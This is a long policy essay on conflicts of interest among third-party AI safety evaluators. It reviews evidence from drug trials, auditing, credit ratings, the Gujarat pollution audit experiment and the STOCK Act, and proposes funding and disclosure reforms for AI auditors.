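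Koivula and Tlaie propose a common fund, run by an independent nonprofit, that would choose and pay the assessors. Each leading company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or about $10 million to $50 million. The fund would rotate assessors who work with a single company and give them a protected way to report interference. The labs would still be paying for the assessments, but an assessor who wrote a harsh report would no longer risk losing the next contract.

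The plan's main weakness is that contributions would be voluntary at first. A lab couldn't dismiss an assessor, but it could stop paying into the fund. The first money would also come from the Frontier Model Forum, a group of AI companies. A compulsory levy would solve both problems. Income limits would need adjusting too, because an auditor that worked only for the fund would get all its income from one payer. That would do little harm, so a limit should be based on the companies an auditor judges rather than on who pays.

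### METR's donations and its need for access

METR relies on donations instead of fees. Its *Why donate?* says this independent funding helps it pursue the most promising research and keep its work accurate. METR now bans gifts from lab employees, but its founder once wrote in *elizabethbarnes’s quick takes* that it was open to them, except from senior decision-makers, if they made up less than half of its funding.

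Evaluators can depend on a few donors as much as on a few clients. The grant-maker Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, gave Epoch AI $22.7 million in October 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Funders*. That grant is larger than the federal testing centre's budget, and a group that lost such a donor would struggle to replace it. A donor that doesn't sell AI has much less reason than a lab to want a clean report, but its staff may still have personal ties to the industry. Carlsmith and Karnofsky both worked at Open Philanthropy before joining Anthropic.

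Donations also can't buy access to an unreleased model. *How the flagship project of the AI Safety Community ended up helping*, an essay by an adviser to the campaign group ControlAI, argues that evaluators depend on labs because the labs decide whether and when they get access and what they must keep secret. It says that insiders at evaluation groups fear losing access if they criticise the companies in public. It also cites an interview in which METR's chief executive said confidentiality agreements had left the group without formal permission to alert anyone to worrying results.

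The author recommends ControlAI as a better use of donors' money and so has a stake in the argument too. But one commenter who disagreed with most of the essay thought evaluators' fear of losing access was a much better criticism than their past jobs at labs. Brundage and colleagues, who include staff of METR and Apollo, also acknowledge that evaluators may soften their conclusions to keep a developer's cooperation.

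METR has since negotiated better terms. For its first Frontier Risk Report, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it test internal models and review non-public evidence. METR said the companies could approve which of that evidence became public but had no editorial control. A company could therefore withhold evidence that supported a criticism but couldn't block the criticism itself. If one of the four refused to take part next time, METR would lose no income but could report much less about that company.

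A legal right of access would help with this more than another donor would. The FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers to give their licensed verifiers timely access to unredacted records, staff and systems, with penalties of up to $1 million a day for violations. Verifiers would have to report any material limit on what they could see. But METR could use that right only if it became a licensed verifier and a developer hired it, and a developer that expected a harsh report could hire another firm.

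## Evidence on whether shares and fees change expert judgement

The arguments for banning shares and for changing who pays both depend on the assumption that money alters what experts conclude. Researchers have tested that assumption in medicine, accounting, stock analysis, credit rating and pollution control. Most could only compare people with and without financial ties, which doesn't show whether the ties changed anyone's conclusions. The best evidence is a field experiment on fees.

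### Personal ties in medicine

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks committees of outside experts to vote on new drugs. Pham-Kanter (2014), in *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees*, compared members' votes with their reported financial interests. The data covered 1,379 members, who cast 15,739 votes at 379 meetings between 1997 and 2011.

FDA advisory committee members whose only financial tie was to the sponsor, the company seeking approval, had 1.49 times the odds of voting in its favour compared with members who had no ties. The odds are the chance of a yes divided by the chance of a no, so this odds ratio would turn a 50% chance of a favourable vote into 60%. Members with ties to both the sponsor and its competitors had an odds ratio of only 1.16, which could easily be chance. The largest effect was among members who served on advisory boards for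 the sponsor alone, whose odds ratio of 4.97 would turn 50% into 83%. Genevieve Kanter, who wrote the study, later described a jump from 50% to 85% for people with an advisory role or an ownership stake, according to AJMC's *ISPOR panelists ask can the FDA advisory committee process be strengthened*.

The evidence that ties to several rivals do less harm is weaker than it looks, although the idea makes sense because an expert paid by four competitors has little reason to care which of them wins. Going by the published p-values, a gap as wide as the one between 1.49 and 1.16 would appear by chance roughly a third of the time even if both kinds of tie had the same effect. The advisory-board figure is also imprecise, and the data are consistent with anything from about 1.6 to 15. The main weakness is that companies probably invite experts who already like their drugs, and those experts might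 have voted yes without the money.

However, Gaffney (2015), in *Conflicts of Interest on FDA's Advisory Committees Don't Matter Much, Paper Finds*, reported a study of the same committees in which conflicts had little practical effect on the outcomes of votes. This could be true even if members with financial ties vote differently. If two members of a 12-person committee have ties to the sponsor alone, and each is 10 percentage points more likely to vote yes, the drug gains an average of 0.2 votes, which will seldom change the majority. *Conflicts of Interest in United States Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees* (2026), a review of 18 studies, found mixed evidence about members' votes. The pattern was much clearer among members of the public who addressed the committees, where those with financial ties had 3.0 to 6.1 times the odds of speaking favourably. Companies may help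 favourable speakers to attend, though, so that figure probably reflects who attended as well as the effect of money on what they said.

Drug trials offer a closer parallel to safety testing, because the investigators produce the evidence instead of voting on it. Ahn, Woodbridge and colleagues (2017), in *Financial ties of principal investigators and randomized controlled trial outcomes*, checked a random sample of 195 drug trials published in 2013 for personal ties between the drug's manufacturer and the first and last authors, such as consulting fees, employment or stock. Of the trials with a tie, 78% had a positive result, compared with 52% of those without. After the researchers adjusted for industry funding, the odds ratio for a positive result was 3.57 (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 7.7).

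That adjustment is useful because it separates investigators' own money from their institution's funding, a distinction similar to that between an evaluator's shares and the fees their employer receives. But the study can't show that the ties caused the results. Companies may seek out the investigators with the most promising drugs, and unfavourable trials may go unpublished more often when the investigators have ties. Only 10% of the investigators owned stock, so the result mostly concerns other payments.

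In *Self-declared stock ownership and association with positive trial outcome*, Falk Delgado and Falk Delgado (2017) examined 509 trials in three leading medical journals. In 81 of these, at least one author declared stock in the company funding the trial. Of those 81 trials, 75% favoured the treatment, compared with 40% of the rest. After adjustment for funding and other declared ties, stock was the only tie still associated with favourable results (odds ratio 3.53, 95% confidence interval 1.59 to 7.86).

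This is the most direct medical evidence on shares, and it has a serious flaw. Companies alone had funded 74 of the 81 trials, and three-quarters of all company-funded trials had company employees among their authors. Drug companies often pay staff partly in stock, so a shareholder on the author list may only indicate that the company ran the trial itself. Companies also tend to pay for large trials when earlier ones have gone well. The researchers urge caution because the ties overlap too much for the adjustment to separate them cleanly. One odds ratio in their tables, for trials with mixed funding, doesn't match the counts printed beside it. The researchers also relied on the ties that authors declared, which may be incomplete, since Ahn and colleagues found 34 investigators with ties that their papers had omitted.

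The association doesn't appear in every study. *Conflicts of Interest and Industry Influence in Randomized Controlled Trials*, a review of 178 hand surgery trials, found no relationship between authors' conflicts and results that favoured the funder.

### Analysts and auditors who own stock

Some stock analysts own shares in the companies they cover. Chan, Lin and colleagues (2018), in *Analysts’ stock ownership and stock recommendations*, collected details of these holdings from research reports that 74 firms issued between 2003 and 2012. Analysts who owned a company's stock put more effort into covering it and made more informative recommendations. They also set more optimistic price targets.

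Shareholders knew more, as defenders of lab equity would expect, but their forecasts were also more optimistic, as critics would predict. The shares may not have caused either difference. According to freewritings.law (2018), the owners tended to be more experienced and had forecast more accurately in the past. People also buy stock they already expect to rise, which would explain some of the optimism. That explanation is weaker for lab staff because they receive shares as pay, although people choose to join a lab partly because they believe in it.

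The Swedish study *Auditor Stock Ownership, Investment Returns, and Audit Quality* (Eugster, Kallunki and colleagues, 2025) examined the private portfolios of auditors at the Big Four, the largest accounting firms. More than half held shares in listed Swedish companies, and those who did tended to issue more aggressive and less conservative audit reports. However, the finding concerns auditors who own individual stocks in general, not shares in the client they are judging. It may mean only that people who enjoy risk both buy shares and give clients the benefit of the doubt.

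An evaluation firm's owners can create a conflict even if its staff have no financial stake in the companies they evaluate. From 2001 to 2010, two investors, Berkshire Hathaway and Davis Selected Advisors, together owned about 23.5% of the credit-rating agency Moody's. Kedia, Rajgopal and Zhou (2015), in *Does it matter who owns Moody's?*, compared its ratings with those of its rival Standard & Poor's. Moody's gave relatively more favourable ratings to companies in which the two investors had important stakes, and the difference was greater where the stakes were larger or older. The researchers checked whether Moody's simply had better information about these companies, and concluded that it didn't.

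This result comes from two shareholders of one agency. If it holds more widely, an investor who owns a quarter of a testing firm and a large stake in Anthropic could affect the firm's reports, and a ban on staff holdings would not prevent that.

### Changing who pays

The strongest evidence on fees comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where highly polluting plants must hire an auditor to measure their emissions three times a year. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state regulator on a two-year experiment. They took all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions and randomly chose about half for a new system with four changes:

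1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, so a plant could no longer shop for a lenient auditor or dismiss a strict one.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees. Plants under the old system reported paying about 24,000 on average, which was often less than it cost to take the measurements.
3. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
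4. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the repeats. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants were within the legal limit for airborne particles, but repeat readings showed that 59% were over it. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, compared with 19% of the repeat readings. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings were false passes. This happened even though the regulator could strip dishonest auditors of their certification and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. That record is a concern for proposals to license AI verifiers, since the threat of losing certification evidently did little in Gujarat when nobody repeated the measurements.

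The new system cut false passes by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more pollution at the plants in the new one, so better auditors joining the new system can't explain the change. Some false reporting continued under the new system. Auditors still placed 39% of particle readings just below the limit, while 14% of repeat readings fell in that range.

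About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the new system than at plants in the old one, mostly because water pollution was 0.30 standard deviations lower. For biochemical oxygen demand, a common measure of organic waste in water, a drop of that size would be about 61 milligrams per litre, twice the legal limit. The dirtiest plants made most of the cuts, probably because the regulator reserves its harshest penalties for them, and the share of readings within the limits barely rose. A few extremely dirty plants also raised the old system's average, which made the effect look larger. When the researchers capped the top 1% of readings, the overall effect fell to 0.11 standard deviations.

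The experiment can't show which of the four changes produced the effect, because every plant in the new system got all of them. There were too few plants to test each change separately. The changes also depend on each other. A central pool achieves little if plants can still choose a lenient auditor, and a higher fee without repeat readings might just pay auditors more for the same invented numbers.

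Two comparisons, neither of them randomized, suggest that checking accuracy and rewarding it mattered in their own right. Reported pollution at plants in the new system rose by 0.26 standard deviations, relative to the other plants, when accuracy pay began. Auditors who had recently had a reading repeated also became more accurate at plants under the old system, where they hadn't expected checks. A proposal that cites Gujarat in support of a common fund for AI audits should therefore include the repeat tests.

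Credit ratings provide a cleaner test of payment alone, though without random assignment. S&P charged investors for its bond ratings until 1974, when it began charging the companies that issued the bonds. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compared S&P's ratings with those Moody's gave the same bonds. Moody's had made the same switch four years earlier, according to Jiang and colleagues' summary of the work. While only Moody's charged issuers, S&P's ratings were lower. After S&P switched, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. They rose only for bonds where S&P had more reason to please the issuer, because it could expect higher fees or because the bond was riskier.

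That last detail makes it harder to attribute the result to an unrelated event in 1974, because the event would have had to affect the same bonds. The study still relies on one change at one agency, and a higher rating isn't necessarily a worse one, since S&P might have been too harsh before. Duflo and colleagues mention a later study by Strobl and Xia that compared two agencies' ratings of the same companies. The agency that charged issuers gave higher ratings, particularly when it seemed to have more business at stake.

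Having someone other than the company being assessed pay for the assessment can also replace one bias with another. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) describes preliminary evidence that raters paid by an investor favour ratings that suit that investor's position. This bias was weaker when the rated company's own investors were more sophisticated, and so better able to scrutinise the rating. Evaluators paid by an insurer or a donor could have a similar bias.

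### Bias that experts don't notice

The pollution auditors in Gujarat were probably lying, since many of them seem not to have taken the readings. Few people expect AI evaluators to invent test results, but there is a worry that they will mislead themselves. *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) calls this process moral seduction, and its theory is that professionals often don't realise how far conflicts of interest have compromised them.

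This can happen when people examine unwelcome evidence more closely than welcome evidence. In the earlier example, a model broke into a test network in 2 of 20 attempts, after the evaluator had repaired a faulty tool. An evaluator with shares might spend an afternoon looking for reasons to discount the two successes and never check whether a faulty tool had spoiled some of the 18 failures. Each step of that work could be reasonable, and the bias would come from scrutinizing only the successes.

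*Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) tested whether people believe their own biased assessments. Participants who were linked to someone with an interest in the answer made public statements and also gave private judgements, for which they had clear incentives to be objective. The private judgements leaned the same way as the public ones, so the researchers concluded that participants believed what they had said publicly and were not just saying what their side wanted to hear.

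Participants in an experiment have no licence or career to protect, so the size of the bias may differ among professionals. The result still supports the commenter who doubted the Anthropic employee's assurance about the share price.

Unconscious bias would also limit the effect of punishment. *The Challenge of Auditor Independence*, testimony to the SEC, objects that regulators treat lost independence as deliberate corruption and so rely on threats and appeals to conscience. Someone who sincerely believes a biased report has no reason to think that a penalty for lying applies to them. Clearer standards may not help much either. Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore argue that very little ambiguity is enough to bias judgements, according to Management And Accounting Web's summary of their work.

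The accounting profession's American institute replies that auditors can be independent enough for people to rely on them, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Impossibility of Auditor Independence*. One argument for this view is based on reputation. *An empirical analysis of changes in the relative timeliness* describes the argument that rating agencies' whole business depends on investors' confidence, so no single fee could be worth risking it. But it also cites evidence that the payment model affects ratings.

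The risk of being sued for serious mistakes also restrains auditors. *Partner wealth and audit quality* (He, Jiang and Wang, 2024) estimated the wealth of American audit partners from the market value of their houses. Wealthier partners delivered better audits, with fewer material corrections to the accounts later. This is consistent with people being more careful when they have more to lose, but better auditors may also earn more.

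The two sides also disagree about what to do while the evidence is incomplete. In *Reports of solving the conflicts of interest in auditing are highly exaggerated*, Bazerman, Moore and colleagues (2006) reply to a critic, Nelson, who wanted to trust the profession and gather more data before changing the system. They think doing nothing is riskier than reform. Whether they are right depends on the reform, since a ban on shares needs less evidence to justify it than a new public body that appoints every auditor.

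Reputation and liability could reduce even unconscious bias if they lead a firm to double-check its close decisions, but both work best when mistakes are discovered and people can tell who made them.

### Comparing shares with fees

The table puts the main results on a common scale. The first two rows apply the published odds ratios to a 50% starting point. The next two rows show raw percentages and adjusted odds ratios. The last row compares audit reports under Gujarat's two systems.

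| Financial tie | Favourable verdicts without it | Favourable verdicts with it | Odds ratio | Randomly assigned? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug adviser's tie to the sponsor alone | 50% | 60% | 1.49 | No |
| Drug adviser's place on the sponsor's advisory board | 50% | 83% | 4.97 | No |
| Trial investigator's personal tie to the manufacturer | 52% | 78% | 3.57 | No |
| Trial author's stock in the funding company | 40% | 75% | 3.53 | No |
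| Pollution auditor chosen and paid by the plant | 68% | 83% | 2.3 | Yes |

The odds ratio is 3.53 for shares and 2.3 for fees, but this doesn't establish that shares matter more, because the figure for shares also reflects every other difference between the trials. Nobody knows how large the effect of owning stock would be in an experiment. If the true odds ratio were only 1.5, stock would still raise favourable verdicts from 40% to 50%, whereas a ratio of 1 would mean it had no effect.

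The Gujarat figure is a causal estimate, but it reflects more than the effect of fees. Auditors in the old system depended on the plant for their pay, no one repeated their tests, and they earned no reward for accuracy. The bond study better isolates the effect of payment and finds a bias in the same direction.

The evidence is therefore considerably stronger for an effect of fees than for an effect of shares, but it doesn't show that fees have the larger effect. The earlier argument that who pays matters more than who owns shares relied on how much an audit firm's owner stands to lose. None of these studies tests that comparison, because none varied both fees and shareholdings among the same people.

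### How far this carries over to AI testing

AI safety testing leaves more room for bias than most of the work in these studies. Researchers running a drug trial normally name the main outcome in advance, and a pollution auditor checks against a numerical legal limit. An AI evaluator often has to decide what counts as a dangerous ability, how much help to give the model and when to stop trying. One lead auditor may also decide a report's wording alone, whereas a committee of 12 can outvote a biased member.

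The restraints that accountants rely on are weaker when errors surface late. In Gujarat, the typical repeat reading came 10 days after the audit. A flaw in an AI model might surface two years later, when the lab has replaced the model and the evaluator has sold their shares and changed jobs. It might also never surface, or cause harm that nobody traces to the model. An evaluator's reputation would then depend on how careful their reports seem and whether labs like working with the evaluator.

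The sums can be larger too. The evaluator with 10,000 Anthropic shares holds $830,000 of stock in one company, while most of the trial investigators with ties had fees rather than stock. These studies provide little evidence about an evaluator whose only exposure is a broad index fund.

The finding about ties to several companies is the hardest to apply to AI, so it may not favour evaluators such as METR, which has worked with five labs. Rival drug companies often compete for the same patients, so a setback for one can help another. But an alarming finding about one AI model could bring restrictions on all of them, and each tie to a lab would then give an evaluator another reason to avoid such a finding.

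Repeat testing is the easiest of the four Gujarat changes to copy in AI. If the lab keeps the old model and the full records, repeating a test can cost little, because nobody has to send engineers to a factory.

On balance, these studies justify expecting some bias towards reassuring reports when an evaluator owns the lab's shares or depends on its fees. They don't justify an estimate of its size, partly because the professions studied have no obvious equivalent of evaluators whose fear of AI pushes them towards alarming reports.

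### An experiment that would settle it

No published study seems to have measured how shares or fees affect AI evaluators. An experiment could do so if the researchers knew which models were dangerous. They could plant a dangerous ability in half of a set of models and prepare complete test records for the whole set. Evaluators would read the records, run further tests and say whether each model was safe.

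Researchers could easily randomise fees. They would tell a random half of the evaluators that the lab will read their reports and choose whom to hire for paid follow-up work, and tell the rest that an independent fund will choose, based on accuracy. Separately, they would tell a random half of all the evaluators that someone will repeat a fifth of their tests. This design would show whether the source of the money or the repeat testing has the larger effect, which the Gujarat experiment couldn't show.

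The effect of owning shares is harder to test, because researchers can't randomly make people long-standing Anthropic shareholders. They could instead recruit evaluators who already own the stock and have them judge records of Claude models, with the company's name removed from a random selection. Researchers would compare each shareholder's judgements with and without the name, so that differences between shareholders and other people wouldn't distort the result. A group without shares would judge the same records to check whether the name alone makes people more trusting. The method fails if evaluators can recognise Claude from its writing, so the records would need careful editing.

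Planting flaws lets researchers run a much smaller experiment. If impartial evaluators pass 20% of dangerous models and biased ones pass 40%, as in the earlier example, researchers would need about 80 verdicts on dangerous models from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. An outsider who could only count reassuring reports would need about 390 reports from each group.

Each evaluator would judge several models, and one person's verdicts tend to be similar, so 300 verdicts on dangerous models would be a more cautious total. Another 300 on safe models would bring the total to 600. At two days each, these would take one person about five and a half years and cost roughly $2 million at Anthropic's engineering salaries. Testing whether shares and fees worsen each other's effects would take several times as many verdicts.

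People who know they are in an experiment may be unusually careful, and a fixed set of records can't show whether a shareholder would have avoided an awkward test. Real audits would be better evidence, but there are too few. If each of the Accord's six signatories had one audit a year, collecting 160 verdicts would take almost 27 years.

Repeating individual tests within each audit would be much faster. If a second team could rerun 50 tests from each audit, six audits a year would provide 300 comparisons, although results from the same auditor would still resemble each other. To learn whether the lab's choice of auditor causes bias, the researchers would also have to assign some auditors at random, but the Accord leaves that choice to the companies.

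## How well disclosure rules have worked

Members of Congress may own and trade shares in the companies their laws affect, as long as they report the trades. Supporters of disclosure would give AI evaluators much the same freedom, so the experience of Congress is a useful guide to what a reporting rule achieves and what happens when nobody enforces it strictly.

### The STOCK Act

The Stop Trading on Congressional Knowledge (STOCK) Act, which became law in April 2012, confirmed that the ban on insider trading applies to members of Congress. The Congressional Research Service's *The STOCK Act, Insider Trading, and Public Financial Reporting by Federal Officials* (2013) explains that they had never been exempt, although many people believed they were. The act's main practical change was to make officials report trades sooner. Since 1978, they had reported trades of more than $1,000 once a year.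 They now have to report each one within 30 days of learning about it, and never more than 45 days after it took place.

The act covers members of Congress, the president, the vice president, and officials and congressional staff above a certain grade or salary. They must also report trades by their spouses and dependent children. Trades in diversified funds go only in the annual report. A junior government scientist who tests AI models might earn too little to file a public report, and so could own shares in a lab without the public finding out.

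Filers report the value of a trade only as a band. The lowest band runs from $1,001 to $15,000 and the next to $50,000, but one of the higher bands runs from $1 million to $5 million. Senator John Hickenlooper reported a family sale of stock in Palantir, a defence technology company, as worth between $2,000 and $30,000. His office told the news site NOTUS that it was worth $3,312. The evaluator with $830,000 of Anthropic shares would report them in the band from $500,001 to $1 million, so readers could tell only that a 5% fall in the share price would cost this person between $25,000 and $50,000.

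The usual penalty for a late report is $200. The statute imposes it only when the report is more than 30 days overdue, so an official can wait up to 75 days after a trade without paying anything. Corporate executives have two business days to report trades in their own company's shares.

Congress soon narrowed public access. The original act would have put the financial reports of nearly 30,000 federal employees on the internet. Employees objected that this would expose them to identity theft and endanger staff working abroad, and a group of them sued. Congress asked the National Academy of Public Administration to study the problem, and in March 2013 the academy concluded that online posting "does little to help detect conflicts of interest and insider trading" and could harm both employees and government work. Within three weeks, Congress had dropped the requirement for most staff. It kept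 online posting for its own members, candidates for Congress, the president, the vice president and the most senior appointees. Other staff still file reports, but the public has to request them from the relevant ethics office.

The academy's finding was about posting reports online, and the academy wanted the rest of the act to continue. But the change made it much harder for outsiders to search thousands of reports for patterns, which is how they usually find conflicts that nobody has complained about.

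### Late reports and small fines

Lawmakers often miss the deadline for reporting trades. Business Insider found that 77 members of the 2021–2022 Congress, about one in seven, had broken the reporting rules. Of these, 40 were Republicans and 37 were Democrats. NOTUS found in May 2026 that more than two dozen lawmakers had reportedly broken them since the previous July. Senator John Hickenlooper disclosed full details of a spouse's sale worth at least $500,000 nearly a year late. In August, Representative Michael Rulli reported trades from as far back as late 2024, according to NOTUS's *An Ohio Congressman Violated the STOCK Act With 22 Late Disclosures*.

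Fines for late disclosure are tiny compared with the trades. Pat Fallon, a Republican from Texas, was late in reporting trades worth between $7.8 million and $17.5 million, and then filed a second batch late. Fallon paid fines of $200 and $400, according to Roll Call, which comes to less than one cent for every $100 of stock. Tom Suozzi, a Democrat from New York, reported 453 trades on a single day in September 2021, some of them more than four years old. The office that investigates ethics complaints for the House then found 31 more trades that Suozzi hadn't disclosed. According to Newsday, Suozzi indicated that the House had never imposed a fine.

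The office referred both cases to the House Ethics Committee, which consists of other House members. The committee unanimously dismissed them. It saw no clear evidence that the members under review had knowingly broken the rules, and said those members were generally unclear about what the rules required. The ethics office had pointed out that every House member receives training on these reports.

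Enforcement in the executive branch has a similar weakness. The Office of Government Ethics reviews officials' reports but can't force them to correct errors. JURIST's *Trump disclosure reveals repeated lapses under ethics laws meant to expose conflicts* (2026) notes that only the Justice Department can enforce the penalties, and the president appoints its leaders.

The act still lets journalists find late reports and name the lawmakers responsible, which they could hardly have done under the old annual system. Publicity may deter some lawmakers more than the $200 late fee does. But journalists can spot a late report only after it has been filed. Trades that a lawmaker never reports, like Suozzi's 31, are usually discovered only if someone with access to other records looks for them.

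### Whether lawmakers beat the market

Researchers have used these reports to test whether lawmakers profit from what they learn at work. The best-known result comes from *Abnormal Returns from the Common Stock Investments of the U.S. Senate* (Ziobrowski, Cheng and colleagues, 2004), which covers about 6,000 trades made between 1993 and 1998. The researchers built a hypothetical portfolio of the stocks senators bought, holding each for a year. Weighted by the size of the trades, it beat the market by 0.85 percentage points a month, while the stocks senators sold lagged by 0.12 points. The researchers concluded that senators had a substantial informational advantage. In congressional testimony and the press, the result became a claim that senators beat the market by 12% a year.

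But four senators made nearly half of those trades. Eggers and Hainmueller pointed out in *Capitol Losses* (2013) that at most three of the earlier study's eight estimates of senators' trading skill were statistically significant. The 12% figure appears only when the senators with the most money and the highest-value trades are given the most weight. Other weightings of the same trades give an advantage about half as large, which could easily be due to chance.

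An invented example shows why weighting matters. Suppose 19 senators each trade $50,000 of stock and exactly match the market, while a twentieth trades $950,000 and beats it by 24%. The average senator beats the market by 1.2%, but weighting by dollars traded raises the average to 12%. Both figures are correct, but the 12% is a poor guide to how senators in general behave, and the 1.2% would hide the one senator who deserves an investigation.

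Eggers and Hainmueller also examined newer data, covering 422 members of both chambers between 2004 and 2008, and found no sign of well-timed trades. They then reconstructed members' portfolios, which earlier studies hadn't done, and found that the average portfolio trailed the market by 2.8 percentage points a year (95% confidence interval 0.5 to 4.9). $100 invested like the average member's portfolio at the start of 2004 would have been worth $69 at the end of 2008, compared with $80 in an index fund.

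Later studies of the average member of Congress reached the same conclusion. Belmont, Sacerdote and colleagues (2022), in *Do senators and house members beat the stock market?*, used trades that members reported under the STOCK Act and found no general advantage. Chen and Sacerdote (2026), in *Capital in the Capitol*, extended the data to 2012–2023 and found that members' portfolios matched the market at best. Members tended to buy what professional analysts recommended, at times when small investors on social media were enthusiastic.

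These results don't show that the STOCK Act worked, because the average member was already doing badly before it passed. They also don't clear every member. Bruce Sacerdote, who worked on both later studies, told The New York Times that serious insider trading by some members was still possible, according to Dartmouth's *Bruce Sacerdote Quoted in NYTimes* (2022).

The most powerful members are the most likely exceptions. *"Captain Gains" on Capitol Hill* (Wei and Zhou, 2025) compared each lawmaker who became a party leader with a similar member who didn't. The future leaders invested no better than their peers before their promotion, but outperformed them by 47 percentage points a year afterwards. The comparison covers trades from the mid-1990s to 2021, but only 20 leaders traded both before and after their promotion, so a few very profitable stocks could account for much of the difference.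 That leaders did better is more believable than the size of the gap, partly because other findings fit. *Political Power, Personal Portfolios, and Risks for Corporate Governance* (2025), the researchers' summary of their work, reports that leaders' trades were more profitable when their own party controlled the chamber. Companies whose shares they sold were also more likely to face investigations or hearings in the following months.

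Eggers and Hainmueller had found that leaders trailed the market too, but they counted committee leaders as well as party leaders, covered only five years and didn't follow the same people before and after a promotion. A few leaders could also have a large advantage even if members' average returns were mediocre. If 5 of 200 members who own shares did 47 points better than before, the average for all 200 would rise by only about 1.2 points, well within the margin of error in *Capitol Losses*.

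### Why returns say little about votes

A lawmaker's returns can't show whether owning shares affected their votes. Suppose a senator with $100,000 of bank stock votes against a strict banking rule to protect it. The rule fails, which keeps the shares 2% higher than they would have been, but a recession then cuts their price by 20%. The senator has gained about $2,000 from a biased vote and still done badly as an investor. A colleague might make a large profit by trading on a tip from a committee hearing without ever casting a biased vote.

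Lawmakers also choose shares for reasons other than profit. Eggers and Hainmueller (2014), in *Political Capital*, found that members of Congress invest unusually heavily in local companies and in companies that contribute to their campaigns. Members already have the most reason to favour these companies, so even a clear link between their shares and their votes might come from local loyalty or campaign money.

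Wei and Zhou looked directly at votes. After a leader bought a company's stock, the leader's party became more likely to support bills that would help the company and oppose bills that would harm it. The company also received more government contracts over the next year or two. This evidence is closer to the question that matters for evaluators, but it has two possible explanations. Leaders may have steered their party towards helping companies they owned shares in, which would be biased judgement, or they may have known what the party was about to do and bought shares in time to profit, which would be insider trading. Disclosing a trade doesn't show which happened.

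The same applies to AI evaluators. An auditor's investment record would reveal almost nothing about whether their reports were too reassuring.

### How disclosure affects advice

Disclosure may change how people behave even without enforcement. It could shame them into more careful work, or make them feel free to favour their own interests because they have given a warning. Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore tested this in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005).

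Researchers asked participants to guess the value of the coins in several jars, which they saw briefly and from a distance. Each guesser received a written suggestion from an adviser who could study the jar more closely. Guessers earned more for accurate answers. The researchers paid some advisers for their guesser's accuracy and others for high guesses. Only some of the guessers whose advisers had this conflict of interest learned about it.

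Advisers whose pay depended on accuracy suggested about $16 on average. Advisers with a hidden conflict suggested about $20, and those with a disclosed conflict suggested about $24. The guessers made some allowance for the warning, answering about $6 below the disclosed advice, compared with about $3 below the advice from advisers with a hidden conflict. But this didn't fully offset the extra exaggeration, and guesses rose from about $17 to about $18 when the conflict was disclosed.

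The researchers suggested that advisers may have exaggerated because they expected guessers to discount their advice, or because they felt that guessers who had been warned had only themselves to blame. Either could happen in AI testing. An evaluator whose report already discloses 10,000 Anthropic shares might write "no significant risk" instead of "no significant risk found in the tests we ran", expecting readers to discount the claim.

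The coin-jar experiment was very different from a safety audit, though. The advisers had no reputation to protect, and nobody repeated their measurements or could punish them. The effect of disclosure also depends on the setting. Huseyn Ismayilov and Jan Potters found no effect in either direction in a different advice game (*Disclosing Advisor's Interests Neither Hurts nor Helps*, 2013). In an experiment by Bryan Church and Xi Kuang (2009), disclosure reduced bias when investors could also pay to penalise their advisers.

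The advisers in the coin experiment also had no way to refuse the conflict. *Nothing to Declare* (2014), by Sunita Sah and George Loewenstein, reports three experiments, with real money at stake, in which advisers could refuse. They were more likely to do so when they knew they would have to disclose the conflict. Advisers who refused could then truthfully tell their advisees that they had no conflict, and the advisees generally benefited.

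The two sets of results are consistent. People who cannot get rid of a conflict can only declare it, and may then feel freer to act on it, while people who can get rid of it may choose to do so in order to have nothing to declare. An auditor with publicly traded shares belongs to the second group. An auditor with unsold equity from a former job at OpenAI, which is still a private company, may belong to the first. Any audit firm that depends on fees from the labs it judges also belongs to the first group.

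The effect of disclosure also depends on how people learn of the conflict. In *The Burden of Disclosure* (2013), Sah, Loewenstein and Cain found that people trusted an adviser less after hearing of a conflict but felt more pressure to follow the advice, partly because refusing would look like an accusation. The pressure eased when someone other than the adviser disclosed the conflict or when people could decide in private. A company director whose auditor discloses a shareholding in a meeting could feel the same pressure. A public register that the director can read beforehand would avoid most of it.

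### A register of AI auditors' holdings

A register for AI auditors would need a much shorter deadline than the STOCK Act's 45 days. METR's search for weaknesses in Anthropic's internal systems took three weeks. Under the 45-day limit, someone who bought shares on the first day of a similar test could keep the purchase secret until more than three weeks after the test ended, when the report might already be out. Auditors should therefore disclose their holdings before they start work and report any change within two business days, as corporate executives must.

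Disclosure entries should give the number of shares instead of a band of values. Anthropic's share price swung widely in its first days of trading, and a reader who knows that an auditor has 10,000 shares can work out how any such change affects the value of the holding. Entries also need to cover options, unvested equity and a partner's holdings, and to give the earliest date the auditor can sell, because that date affects the incentive to delay bad news.

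Federal employees' objections in 2013 are a good reason to limit what becomes public. AI auditors handle secrets that thieves and foreign governments would want, and a list of the auditors with the most money at stake in a lab could help someone choose whom to bribe or threaten. The public register could therefore name only the people who can change a report's conclusions, including the lead auditor, the firm's owners and any specialist who decides whether an awkward result counts. Other staff could file the same details privately with whoever runs the register. Nobody would need to list their house, their savings or shares in unrelated companies.

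Listing holdings in every AI company, not only the one being tested, would also protect confidential work. If METR's staff declared Anthropic holdings only when they began testing an Anthropic model, each new declaration would reveal the project.

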